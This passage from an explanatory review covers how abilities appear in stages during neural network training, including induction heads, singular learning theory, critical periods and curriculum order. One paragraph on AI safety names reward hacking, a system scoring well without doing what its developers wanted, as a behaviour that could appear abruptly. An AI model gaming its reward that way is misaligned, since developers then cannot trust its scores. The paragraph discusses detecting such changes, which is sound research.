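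Olsson and colleagues also altered models to test whether induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning. Models with one layer never formed induction heads and never learned much from context. The researchers then changed the design so that each key could include information from the previous word, which otherwise requires the first head. With this change, one-layer models showed the improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads after training removed almost all in-context learning.

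The case is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for some of them and didn't remove heads from the largest. They also suggest that models may instead learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would make both induction heads and other ways of using context possible.

Van der Maas and Molenaar would ask whether anything outside the network changed at the same moment. Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change in the learning rate that coincided with the formation of induction heads. The learning rate is harder to rule out as a cause in Pythia, where induction heads appear at around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, while the rate is still rising.

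Text length also affects when induction heads appear. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified transformer and found that the time an induction head takes to appear grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context from 512 to 1,024 tokens would therefore make it take about four times as long. Engineers choose this length, so when the heads appear in a particular model is weak evidence of any natural timetable of learning.

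### Which heads matter for learning from examples

For several years, many researchers assumed that induction heads also explained how models learn tasks from a few solved examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights and compared induction heads with a second type of attention head, function-vector heads.

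A function vector is a list of numbers that summarises a task. When the prompt is "hot → cold, tall → short, big →", certain attention heads carry something like "give the opposite", and adding their output to the network can make it give opposites without any useful examples. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer made sense. They then replaced one head's activity with its average activity on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

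Induction heads and the heads that carry function vectors were mostly different. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads of each type did not overlap at all, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But a head that scored high on one measure usually scored fairly high on the other. Disabling the strongest induction heads therefore also disables some heads that carry function vectors.

When Yin and Steinhardt left those shared heads intact, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion weights reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads reduced it much more. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, which compares the 500th and 50th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, although the gap shrank as models grew. The earlier finding therefore holds for that measure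 but doesn't extend to few-shot tasks in larger models.

The two types also develop at different times and speeds. In the Pythia models, induction heads strengthened sharply around step 1,000 of 143,000, then levelled off or declined slightly. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads strengthened, then kept improving slowly. Learning from context can therefore look sudden or gradual, depending on which part of it researchers measure.

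Many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt saw none change in the opposite direction. They think induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. This would be the kind of dependence stage theorists had in mind, and unlike with addition and multiplication, neither mechanism obviously contains the other. But some function-vector heads never behaved like induction heads, and the evidence comes from only eight checkpoints per model. A proper test would be to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still formed. Yin and Steinhardt propose this experiment but did not run it.

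### An ability that can fade

Piaget's criterion of integration requires each stage to incorporate the one before. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that a network can acquire in-context learning and then lose it.

The study used small transformers trained on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed eight characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character whose label the network had to predict. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the ninth. Each class kept the same label throughout training, so the network could succeed either by finding a matching character in the sequence and copying its label, or by memorising the label of every class.

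The researchers used two tests to tell these methods apart. In the first, they randomly relabelled the characters 0 or 1 for each sequence, so only copying would work. In the second, no matching character appeared in the sequence, so only memory would work. Accuracy on the first test rose and later fell back towards chance, while accuracy on the second slowly increased. The training loss kept falling throughout, so the loss alone did not show that the network was losing an ability.

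An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the decline began. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for up to 50 million steps. Deeper networks did not keep the ability any better, but it faded more slowly when there were more classes to memorise. When some classes were moderately more common than others, the ability both appeared and faded later. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it from fading. Singh and colleagues also found some preliminary evidence that the circuits for copying and for memory compete.

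These results don't show that language models lose in-context learning in ordinary training. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the score stayed constant after the window, and new text is full of names and phrases that no model could have memorised. When Singh and colleagues replaced the images with word representations from the Llama models, the ability still faded, but the task remained artificial. The experiment does show that a network can lose an earlier method when a later one works equally well on its training data.

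### Singular learning theory

In these studies, researchers started with a structure they already knew about and looked for when it formed. Researchers can also use singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, to look for changes without knowing in advance what they are.

The theory concerns an ideal Bayesian learner. Unlike gradient descent, which follows one setting of the weights, this learner assigns a probability to every possible setting and revises these probabilities as examples arrive. We can divide the settings into regions, each containing settings that solve the task in a similar way. After n examples, the most probable region is approximately the one with the lowest free energy:

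F = nL + λ log n

L is the average loss of the best setting in the region, and the logarithm is natural. λ is the region's learning coefficient, which measures how complex its solution is. The first term, which penalises poor predictions, grows in proportion to n, while the second, which penalises complexity, grows only with log n.

Suppose a simple region has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and a complex region has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 40.

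| Examples n | F of the simple region | F of the complex region | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 766 | simple |
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,268 | simple |
| 31,000 | 15,603 | 15,604 | about equal |
| 100,000 | 50,115 | 49,461 | complex |

The two are equal when the complex region's reduction in loss, 0.01n, matches the penalty for its extra complexity, 30 log n, which happens near n = 31,000. The change is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on F. Ignoring the formula's smaller terms, adding more examples of the same kind shifts the odds from about 10,000 to 1 in favour of the simple region at n = 30,000 to about 6,600 to 1 in favour of the complex one at n = 32,000.

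This is closer to van der Maas and Molenaar's idea of a jump than the linear network's S-shaped curve was, because two separate solutions exist at the same time. But the ideal learner switches as soon as the second solution becomes better, so it would switch back at the same point if the examples were taken away. In van der Maas and Molenaar's model, the switch up and the switch back down can happen at different points.

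### What the learning coefficient measures

The local learning coefficient measures λ around one setting of the weights. It depends on how quickly the set of nearby settings with acceptable loss shrinks as we require a lower loss.

If a network has a single weight w whose best value is 0, and its extra loss is w², then that loss stays below ε only when w is within √ε of zero. Making ε 10,000 times smaller makes the permitted range 100 times smaller. If the extra loss is w⁴, the range becomes only 10 times smaller, and if the weight has no effect, the range doesn't shrink. The range is proportional to ε^λ, with λ equal to 1/2, 1/4 and 0 in the three cases.

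When the weights act separately like this, their contributions add up. A network with 100 weights, all of the first kind, has a λ of 50. If 60 of them have no effect, λ is 20. A network can therefore become more complex or simpler during training while its number of weights stays the same. In real networks the weights interact and nobody can calculate λ by hand, so researchers estimate it. They start from a checkpoint, change its weights at random while keeping them close to their original values, and measure how much the loss rises on average. A larger rise means a more complex solution.

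### Five stages in a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated this coefficient throughout the training of a transformer with two attention layers and about 3 million weights. They placed a boundary wherever the coefficient briefly stopped changing, which divided training into five stages. They set these boundaries before examining what the model had learned on either side.

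| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | It began to use word position and learned common runs of three and four tokens |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads strengthened |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and predictions began to improve with context |
| 5 | from 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

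The model had a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens, so it had to assemble many words from pieces. In the first stage, it got better at predicting pairs such as "strugg" and "le". In the second, it improved on longer runs such as "h", "on", "or" and "able". In the third and fourth, the largest gains included pieces of "Dursley" once the name had already appeared. This agrees with the order Michaelov and colleagues found in much larger models, which learned two-word statistics before longer runs.

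Some changes inside the network began before they affected behaviour. The heads that would later form the induction mechanism began to exchange information in the second stage, before their attention or the model's predictions had visibly changed. In McClelland's balance-scale network, the connections that carried distance also strengthened before they changed any answers. Piaget called this kind of preparation consolidation, and researchers could observe it directly in these networks.

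But an induction head relies on a previous-token head, so the order of stages three and four is partly built in, and Brainerd's objection applies to mechanisms as well as to skills.

The first four stages appeared in all five runs with different seeds, which is good evidence of a shared order within this design. The last stage was less consistent, and in three of the runs the method divided it further. The procedure is automatic once someone has chosen its settings, but Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries also depend on those choices: how far apart the checkpoints are, how much the curve is smoothed, how flat it must be to count as a pause, and whether time is measured in steps or in the logarithm of steps.

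The third stage is puzzling because the coefficient fell, which means the model became simpler while it was building something new. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with 50,000 weights to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. It first ignored the examples, then learned to use them, and later became much simpler as many of the weights in one of its components went to zero. During those later stages, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Saxe and colleagues' linear network and the standard example from singular learning theory only ever become more complex, so neither explains the stages in which these models became simpler.

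### When one example helps another

A stage might also show in how a network responds to its training data. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that also involved Hoogland, measured how giving one training example slightly more weight changes the loss on another. Researchers call this effect influence, and the usual methods treat it as fixed throughout training.

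Lee and colleagues started with a linear network like the one Saxe and colleagues had analysed, which learned about plants, birds and mammals. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, extra weight on the dog helped it learn about the sparrow. When it later began separating mammals from birds, the same extra weight did harm, because the network now had to distinguish the dog from the sparrow.

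They also predicted that influence should peak during a transition. At that point, an ideal learner is divided between an old solution and a new one, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and this adds an extra term to the influence between two examples:

p(1 − p) × (change in the first example's loss) × (change in the second's)

If the losses fall by 2 and 1 between the old solution and the new one, the term is 0.5 when the learner is evenly divided between them, but only 0.02 when it is 99% committed to either. The peaks are highest for the examples on which the two solutions differ most, so the peaks indicate what changes in the transition as well as when it happens. Van der Maas and Molenaar's warning signs of a jump also included stronger reactions to small disturbances.

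In the small network, the peaks matched the points where it began learning a new distinction. Lee and colleagues checked this by retraining it with examples removed for short periods, and the removal did the most damage at the predicted time. They then measured influence in language models, using tokens such as brackets and repeated sequences, and found sudden changes that coincided with the known transitions. This second method supports the stages, but it is not fully independent of the first because both rest on the same theory and sample weights in a similar way.

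### From an ideal learner to gradient descent

The theory describes what a Bayesian learner would believe after n examples, whereas actual training adjusts a single setting of the weights to reduce the loss. A better region may exist long before gradient descent reaches it, and the delay may come from a saddle point rather than from the balance between loss and complexity. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian learner is an idealised model of training, and they test its predictions on real networks.

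Another problem is that the local learning coefficient is defined only where no small change in the weights can lower the loss, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at such a point. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates when they kept the disturbed weights close enough to the checkpoint, but they describe the reason as an open question. They cite earlier work on small networks in which the Bayesian learner and gradient descent both switched rapidly between solutions. For language models, they found that changes in complexity coincide with changes in structure and behaviour, but they did not show that one causes the other.

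Researchers in AI safety care about such changes because a dangerous behaviour could also appear abruptly. Olsson and colleagues give the example of reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Developers can test only for behaviours that somebody has thought of, but a measure like the learning coefficient could in principle show them that something else has changed. They would still need to do separate work to find out what the change was, and so far the method has detected only large changes in small models.

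### Whether the scoring creates the jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many apparent jumps come from how researchers score answers. They were writing about models of increasing size, but the argument also applies to checkpoints of one model. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

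| Chance that one token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The improvement from 50% to 70% is almost invisible in the second column. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues found mostly smooth curves when they plotted continuous measures instead, but accepted that some real discontinuities might exist. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the objection as an unresolved dispute. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that researchers also need to interpret a score against what would count as mastery of the task.

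*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on multiple-choice exams, using accuracy and two continuous scores, including the probability of the correct answer. All three began to improve only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level, which shows that all-or-nothing scoring did not create the threshold. But a model may pass through that level of loss slowly, so the result doesn't establish that the ability appears suddenly during training.

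*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares many training runs that differ only in random seed. On an addition task with longer numbers, the results fell into two clusters, even when the researchers scored each run on a continuous measure, its highest loss on any single token. Two clusters are one sign of a jump, but, as with Bentler's conservation scores, they don't show how any individual learner got from one cluster to the other.

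The objection applies only weakly to the induction-head results, because loss and attention strength are both continuous measures. It applies much more to dates based on a threshold such as 80% correct, like those in the study of 91 tasks.

### Linear and logarithmic time

Even with a continuous score, a curve can look sudden or gradual depending on how its time axis is drawn. For example, suppose an invented model scores 100 × t/(t + 1,000) after t steps. The table shows its score over 100,000 steps, at six evenly spaced points along each version of the time axis.

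| Position on the axis | Linear axis: step | Score | Logarithmic axis: step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| One fifth | 20,000 | 95 | 10 | 1 |
| Two fifths | 40,000 | 98 | 100 | 9 |
| Three fifths | 60,000 | 98 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Four fifths | 80,000 | 99 | 10,000 | 91 |
| End | 100,000 | 99 | 100,000 | 99 |

On the linear axis, the score rises sharply almost at once and then stays level. On the logarithmic axis, it changes little at first, rises gradually through the middle and flattens at the end. The rise from 10% to 90% takes up 9% of the linear axis and 38% of the logarithmic one. Neither plot is a good guide to the mechanism. This model learns fastest at its first step and slows down from then on, so the flat start on the logarithmic plot is an effect of the axis.

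One critic argued in an online discussion that Hoogland and colleagues' stages are only roughly discrete, and that the known transitions seem to take up a fair share of training time on a logarithmic scale, perhaps more than 5%. The window that Olsson and colleagues found, from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, fits this estimate. In a run as long as Pythia's, it would be 0.8% of the training but nearly 6% of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1. The fourth stage of Hoogland and colleagues' model lasted from step 8,500 to step 17,000. That is half of all the training up to that point, so it can count as a distinct stage but not as a sudden change.

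The bump in Olsson and colleagues' loss curve is more convincing evidence of a sudden change than the narrowness of their window. The loss began to fall faster than before, which never happens in the invented curve. This acceleration was real, though it wasn't necessarily a jump between two stable states.

The critic also offered a simpler explanation than singular learning theory. Some abilities need several components, and each component is of little use until the others are in place, so progress is slow at first and then speeds up. For example, an induction head needs its previous-token head. This is much like the two weights in a row in the linear network, and it explains the S-shaped curves without appealing to a Bayesian learner. Neither this explanation nor singular learning theory yet explains why the learning coefficient should fall in the third stage.

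The same critic doubted that the method would help with safety, and expected the behaviours that matter most to be spread across much of the network. These behaviours might develop gradually, or through so many tiny transitions that the overall change looks smooth.

### Breakthroughs under a smooth curve

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such small transitions. Michaud and colleagues had suggested that a smooth average loss can conceal many sudden gains, and that predicting a single word may require several pieces of knowledge at once. Tracking the loss on each word would not separate those pieces, so Kangaslahti and colleagues also split each word's loss according to the direction in which the weights moved.

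Over a short step, moving in one direction changes the loss by roughly the slope in that direction times the distance moved. If the slopes in two directions are −2 and 3, and the weights move by 0.1 in the first and −0.05 in the second, the two directions contribute −0.2 and −0.15, and the loss falls by 0.35. The full method adds a correction for curvature. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions in which the loss curved most strongly at various checkpoints and discarded those that did not reduce the loss over training as a whole. They then grouped the examples whose losses changed together along each remaining direction.

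Kangaslahti and colleagues tried this on a model that learned to add two three-digit numbers. When they grouped examples by their ordinary loss curves, the groups corresponded to digit positions, because the model learned different digits at different times. When they separated the directions, they also found a group of examples that required carrying. In 348 + 271, for example, 4 + 7 makes 11, so the tens digit is 1 and the carried 1 makes the hundreds digit 6 instead of 5. The model had learned to carry at a distinct time, which could not be seen in the ordinary curves. They also report groups with a recognisable meaning in an English language model.

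The carrying result shows that a smooth loss curve is poor evidence of smooth learning, but it is less clear that every hidden change was sudden. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a very gradual curve has such a point. They call the breakthrough hidden if the overall loss is already flat at that point. Their formula can therefore show when a skill developed fastest, but the shape of the individual curve is needed to tell whether the skill developed within a small part of training.

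## Experiments that alter the training

The order in which a model learns two abilities cannot show whether the second depends on the first, so researchers have to change the training to find out. Yin and Steinhardt proposed such an experiment for induction heads but did not run it. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) ran one for grammar in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*.

### Blocking attention to grammar

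The researchers used BERT, a model that fills in missing words. In the sentence "The bird builds ugly nests", "nests" is the object of "builds", and "ugly" describes "nests". Both words help the model fill in "nests" when it is missing. During training, some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in such relations. For example, one head may link adjectives to their nouns, and another may link verbs to their objects.

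The researchers measured this structure by treating the word that a head attended to most as its prediction of which words belong together. For each type of relation, they picked the best head and counted how often its predictions matched an existing grammatical analysis of newspaper articles.

In three runs that differed only in seed, this score rose abruptly and then levelled off. Accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs began to climb shortly afterwards. The loss fell steeply during both rises, between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The learning rate had stopped rising at step 10,000, so no scheduled change explains the timing. The rises also stayed abrupt when the researchers used continuous scores, and when they measured time by how far the weights had moved instead of by steps.

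The structure could still be a by-product of training that does nothing for grammar. Among 25 published copies of BERT that differ only in seed, those with more of the structure were no better at grammar. Chen and colleagues therefore trained new models with an extra term in the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ γ(i, j)

The sum covers every pair of grammatically related words i and j in the text. For each pair, γ(i, j) is the strongest attention from i to j in any head, plus the strongest from j to i. A positive λ penalises this attention and so suppresses the structure, while a negative λ promotes it. If λ is 0.001 and a passage contains 400 such pairs with an average γ of 1.5, the penalty is 0.6. Lowering the average to 0.5 reduces the penalty to 0.2, so training will push the model in that direction unless its prediction loss rises by more than 0.4.

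The table gives the averages over three runs of each kind.

| Grammatical attention | Loss at step 100,000 | Minimal pairs right | Loss at step 300,000 | Minimal pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

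At step 300,000, the ordinary models scored 25 points above guessing and the suppressed models scored 12, so the suppressed models had learned about half as much. The exact difference is uncertain because both averages have a standard error of 5 points. The timing supports the same conclusion, because when the researchers made the structure appear earlier or later, the rise in grammar scores shifted with it and always came after it.

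This is much better evidence of dependence than the order alone. Brainerd's objection about addition and multiplication is also weaker here, since a model can prefer a correct sentence without any head that tracks grammatical relations. The suppressed models did so on many pairs, so the researchers' conclusion that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability seems slightly too strong. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks for which models get some extra training, the suppressed models had almost caught up by step 300,000, averaging 0.73 against 0.74 for the normally trained models.

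The models rewarded for extra structure predicted text much worse than the ordinary ones, and their grammar scores were at most two points higher. Perhaps a model needs a certain amount of the structure and gains little from more. That would explain why the 25 copies of BERT showed no correlation, since all of them may have had enough.

One weakness of the experiment is that the penalty also discourages attention to neighbouring words, because grammatically related words are often next to each other. The suppressed models did pay less attention to neighbouring words, which may account for some of the damage to grammar. Chen and colleagues accept that a closely related structure could be responsible for the effect. A further experiment could penalise attention to words that are just as close but grammatically unrelated, and test whether grammar suffers as much.

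### Why a short delay helped

Models trained with the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps had a slightly lower loss at step 100,000 than models trained without it. To explain this, the researchers studied what models learn under the penalty. When the penalty was never lifted, the loss dropped steeply at around step 6,000, well before the grammatical structure would normally appear. At the same time, the models became better at using long stretches of context.

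Chen and colleagues conclude that these models had learned another strategy, which relies on the meaning of words further away. If a passage mentions eggs and feathers, for example, "nests" is a reasonable guess even without "builds" just before it. The researchers think the two strategies compete during normal training, and that a short period of suppression gives the second one time to develop. What the model learns this way may even help it learn grammar later, since the grammatical structure appeared sooner and more strongly after a brief suppression.

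Brief suppression gave the models a small, temporary benefit. The loss improved by 0.02, and the one-point gain in grammar could easily be chance. By step 300,000, the ordinary models had caught up.

Longer suppression had a more serious effect. Removing the penalty around step 6,000, in the middle of the other strategy's steep drop, left the models worse on every measure than removing it earlier or later. When the researchers removed it well after that point, the abrupt rise in grammatical attention never occurred, even though the penalty no longer prevented it. Something that happens early in training can therefore prevent a later development. In children and animals, researchers call a time when this can happen a critical period.

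### Learning a second language late

People who start learning a language as adults usually master its grammar less well than those who start as small children. But adults who emigrate rarely forget their first language, whereas children can. One study of Korean-born adults who had been adopted by French families as children found that they no longer recognised Korean, although some had lived in Korea for as long as eight years.

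Researchers disagree about whether the brain becomes less flexible on a biological schedule or because of learning itself. The idea that learning reduces flexibility comes partly from older simulations with small networks. In a common type of unit, whose activity a lies between 0 and 1, each correction to the unit's weights is proportional to a(1 − a). Early in training, a is often near 0.5, so this factor is about 0.25. If training drives a to 0.99, the factor drops to about 0.01, and the same error changes the weights about 1/25 as much.

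If all successful learners became less able to learn a new language after learning their first, language models should too. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*. They trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa on subtitles, books and Wikipedia articles, and varied when the models began learning a second language.

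| Condition | First half of training | Second half of training |
|---|---|---|
| One language | English | More English, from other texts |
| Both from the start | German and English in alternation | German and English in alternation |
| Late English | German | English |
| Late English, German continues | German | German and English in alternation |
| Late English, less flexible model | German | English, with a penalty for changing weights that matter for German |

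Other runs used Finnish instead of German. The models went through about 600 million tokens of each language six times, except in the first condition, which has only English, and the fourth, which has extra German. Models that started English late therefore saw as much of it as models that started early. People who start a language late have usually also had less practice by the time they are tested, and the experiment removes this difference.

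The models trained only on English did best. Those that started English late did slightly better than those trained on both languages from the start, whereas people clearly benefit from starting early. The difference between the two bilingual groups was clearest with RoBERTa; with GPT-2, both got about 75% of the BLiMP pairs right. When the researchers increased the training to 48 passes through each language, which delayed the start of English much further, the two groups scored almost the same.

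To study forgetting, they reversed the order and trained models on English first. Once the English text stopped, the models quickly lost most of what they had learned, and by the end they predicted English almost as badly as if they had never seen it. In the 48-pass runs, which began with German or Finnish, the models still forgot a great deal of that language, so longer training did little to prevent forgetting. But models that kept seeing some English alongside the new language lost none of their ability in English.

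The two results may be connected, because a model that has switched to English can overwrite its German, while one learning both languages has to retain both. This could give the late learner an advantage unrelated to age. The fourth condition removes that advantage by continuing the German training. In that condition, GPT-2 learned English less well than when German was dropped, but RoBERTa learned it better.

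### Making a model less flexible

In the last condition, Constantinescu and colleagues tried to produce a critical period deliberately. After the model had learned its first language, they added a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of training on the first language, and wᵢ is its current value. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in that weight changes the model's predictions. Suppose Fᵢ is 10 for one weight and 0.1 for another, and both move by 0.5. The first adds 2.5λ to the penalty and the second only 0.025λ. The model can therefore still learn, but mostly by changing weights that have little effect on its predictions in the first language.

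With this penalty, the models kept much of their first language and learned the second one less well, as older learners do. More training didn't overcome this limit. The strength of the penalty determined the balance between the two languages. Keeping the first language intact raised surprisal in the second by about 1.5 nats, or 2.2 bits, which means the model typically gave the right token about 4.5 times less probability.

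A penalty for changing weights predictably preserves old knowledge and hinders new learning, and the researchers chose its strength so that the two languages would end up about equal. The experiment is more useful for showing that one cause can produce both effects, so a theory of human critical periods would not need separate explanations for why adults struggle with a new language and why they keep their old one.

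On a strong version of the experience theory, every successful learner must become less flexible. The results without the penalty count against this version, since a single counterexample is enough to refute it. But they don't show that the human critical period is innate, because people may still become less flexible through experience even if these models don't.

The models may also be an unfair counterexample. Developers normally lower the learning rate as training goes on, which makes the weights change less. Constantinescu and colleagues did this too, but raised the rate again when the second language began, as is usual when a model starts on new material. They acknowledge that this may have restored some flexibility artificially. The models were also far from fluent, scoring well below the 89% rate at which people agree with the BLiMP answers. A defender of the experience theory could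 reply that the models had not learned their first language well enough to become set in it.

### Blurred images and late language

Unlike these language models, vision networks can show critical periods without a special penalty. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained networks to recognise objects in pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each picture to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. After a certain number of passes through the data, they switched to clear pictures and trained for another 160 passes.

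If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never fully recovered, and its final error rate was up to three times as high. In another experiment, the pictures were blurred for only 40 passes in a row. The blur did the most harm when it began around pass 30, during the period of fastest learning, and little or none when it came late. Kittens with one eye covered for 10 to 12 days show a similar pattern of sensitivity.

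Networks recovered quickly, with no lasting effect, from a period in which all the pictures were upside down or the names of the objects were swapped. Even replacing every picture with random noise did less harm than blurring. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns nothing about pictures from noise, but learns from blurred images that pictures contain no fine detail.

They also examined the networks' Fisher information, the same quantity that Constantinescu and colleagues used in their penalty. It rose quickly at the start of training and then fell, and the networks were most sensitive to blur when their Fisher information was high. The middle layers became the most important in networks trained on clear pictures, and the top layer in those trained on blurred ones. If the pictures became clear early enough, the network could reorganise, but later on the importance of each layer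 hardly changed. The critical period appeared even with a constant learning rate, so a falling learning rate does not fully explain it.

The vision and language results are compatible if early experience does lasting harm only when it leaves out something that later learning needs. A network trained on blurred pictures does not need to develop layers that detect fine detail. German text leaves no such gap, because a model trained on it learns to use word order, agreement and the topic of a passage, and much of this is useful for English. Switching to English may therefore be more like turning upside-down pictures the right way up than like removing a blur.

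This explanation is an inference from two different kinds of network, but it fits another of Constantinescu and colleagues' findings, that what carries over from a first language to English seems to be fairly general. They tried ten first languages, from Dutch to Korean, and found that how closely the language was related to English made only a small difference to how well the model predicted English text, and no consistent difference to its grammar scores. Even training on Java, a programming language, led to better English grammar scores than training on most of the human languages did, though they warn that such differences could be due to chance.

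A closer human parallel to the blurred pictures is a deaf child who has no access to a sign language until late childhood, and there is strong evidence that such children have lasting difficulties with language. Constantinescu and colleagues did not simulate this case, because a model would first need experience of something other than language. Researchers could get closer to it by training a model first on sentences with their words in random order, then on normal text. If the explanation is right, a long enough period of scrambled text should do lasting harm. Long suppression had a lasting effect in BERT, which suggests that this is possible, although the damage there came from a penalty and the text was normal throughout.

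### Starting small

Children and models also receive language in a different order. Toddlers hear short sentences from their parents and read newspaper articles only when they are older, whereas developers usually shuffle a model's training text. Perhaps children learn complex grammar partly because they hear simple sentences first.

In 1993 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in artificial sentences, some of which had nested clauses, as in "The boys who the dog chases run". The network did poorly when it received the full mixture of sentences from the beginning. It succeeded when Elman started with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. It also succeeded with the full mixture when he erased its memory every few words at first, then less and less often.

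Elman called this the importance of starting small. A network with a short memory can learn only the relations between nearby words, such as a subject and the verb right after it. Learning these first gives it a better chance of later learning the connection between "boys" and "run" across the clause that separates them. On this view, a young child's limited memory is an advantage because it filters the input, even if adults don't simplify their speech.

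In 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut failed to confirm the effect. In their simulations, similar networks learned nested sentences without simplified input or limited memory. When they made the artificial language more like English by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs, starting small became a disadvantage. The restrictions help a network connect words across a nested clause. In "The dog that the boy feeds barks", for instance, "barks" fits "dog" much better than "boy". A network trained at first only on simple sentences gets no practice in using such clues over a distance.

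Rohde and Plaut also suspected that Elman's network had failed on the full mixture because its initial weights were very small. This is plausible because, in Saxe and colleagues' linear network, smaller initial weights lengthened the plateau before learning sped up. Elman's network may have needed larger initial weights or more time, and the simple sentences may have compensated for the small weights.

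Chen and colleagues offer another reason why easy material might not help. Simple text encourages simple strategies, which improve early performance but may then keep the model from finding better ones. They note that training in order of difficulty rarely benefits large models. In their own experiment, they took the opposite approach, using brief suppression to delay a simple strategy that the model would have adopted by itself.

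### Real and artificial childhoods

Elman's sentences were artificial, but transcripts of adults talking to children allow a more realistic test. In *Is child-directed speech effective training data for language models?* (2024), Feng, Goodman and Frank trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa on 29 million words of such speech. They ordered the transcripts by the child's age and compared this with other orders, including the reverse. The models' final scores on tests of grammar and word meaning were about the same in every order. The order of sentences within a conversation did affect the results, so the models could use some kinds of order.

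Child-directed speech was also not especially good training data compared with other sources. Feng and colleagues concluded that children probably learn so much from so few words mainly because they learn more efficiently, rather than because their input is better. But transcripts leave out the tone of voice, the objects in view and the adult's reactions to what the child does, and any of these could help a child more than the order of the words.

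Nomura (2026), in *Listen and Chant Before You Read*, makes a much bolder claim for training in a childlike order. Infants respond to rhythm and melody before they know any words, so Nomura trained small transformers first on piano music, then on poetry, and finally on Wikipedia articles. The music tokens represented the position, pitch, length and loudness of each note. When the models moved on to English, they kept their attention and other internal weights, but the part that represents individual tokens restarted from random values.

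The results below are perplexities for the smallest models, averaged over five seeds. Perplexity expresses average surprisal as a number of equally likely options, so lower is better.

| Training before the prose | Passes through the prose | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 423 |
| None | 5 | 367 |
| Piano music | 3 | 373 |
| Computer-generated music | 3 | 372 |
| Piano music, then poetry | 3 | 349 |

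Music helped the models learn English faster, even though the two have no tokens in common. Larger versions also kept an advantage when Nomura trained them until they had almost stopped improving. Their average perplexity was 113, compared with 120 for models that had started with prose. But the experiment doesn't show that the models benefited from a childlike sequence, because it didn't test poetry and prose without music, or poetry before music. The poetry was also extra English text, which would probably have helped wherever it came in training.

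The comparison with five passes of prose was meant to rule out the possibility that the music-and-poetry models had simply trained for longer. It matches the number of batches of poetry and prose but leaves out the music. Nomura stopped the music phase only after 20 passes in a row without improvement. If the batches were the same size throughout, 20 passes through the full set of piano music would add about 40,000 batches to the 14,600 that the comparison counts. (Each music batch takes less computation, because the vocabulary is much smaller.)

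The models were also tiny, with 33,000 to 400,000 weights by Nomura's count, compared with 137 million in Constantinescu and colleagues' GPT-2. Nomura acknowledges that the effect may not persist in larger models. The experiment measured only perplexity, so its results don't show the order in which the models learned grammar or anything else.

### Which orders depend on the data

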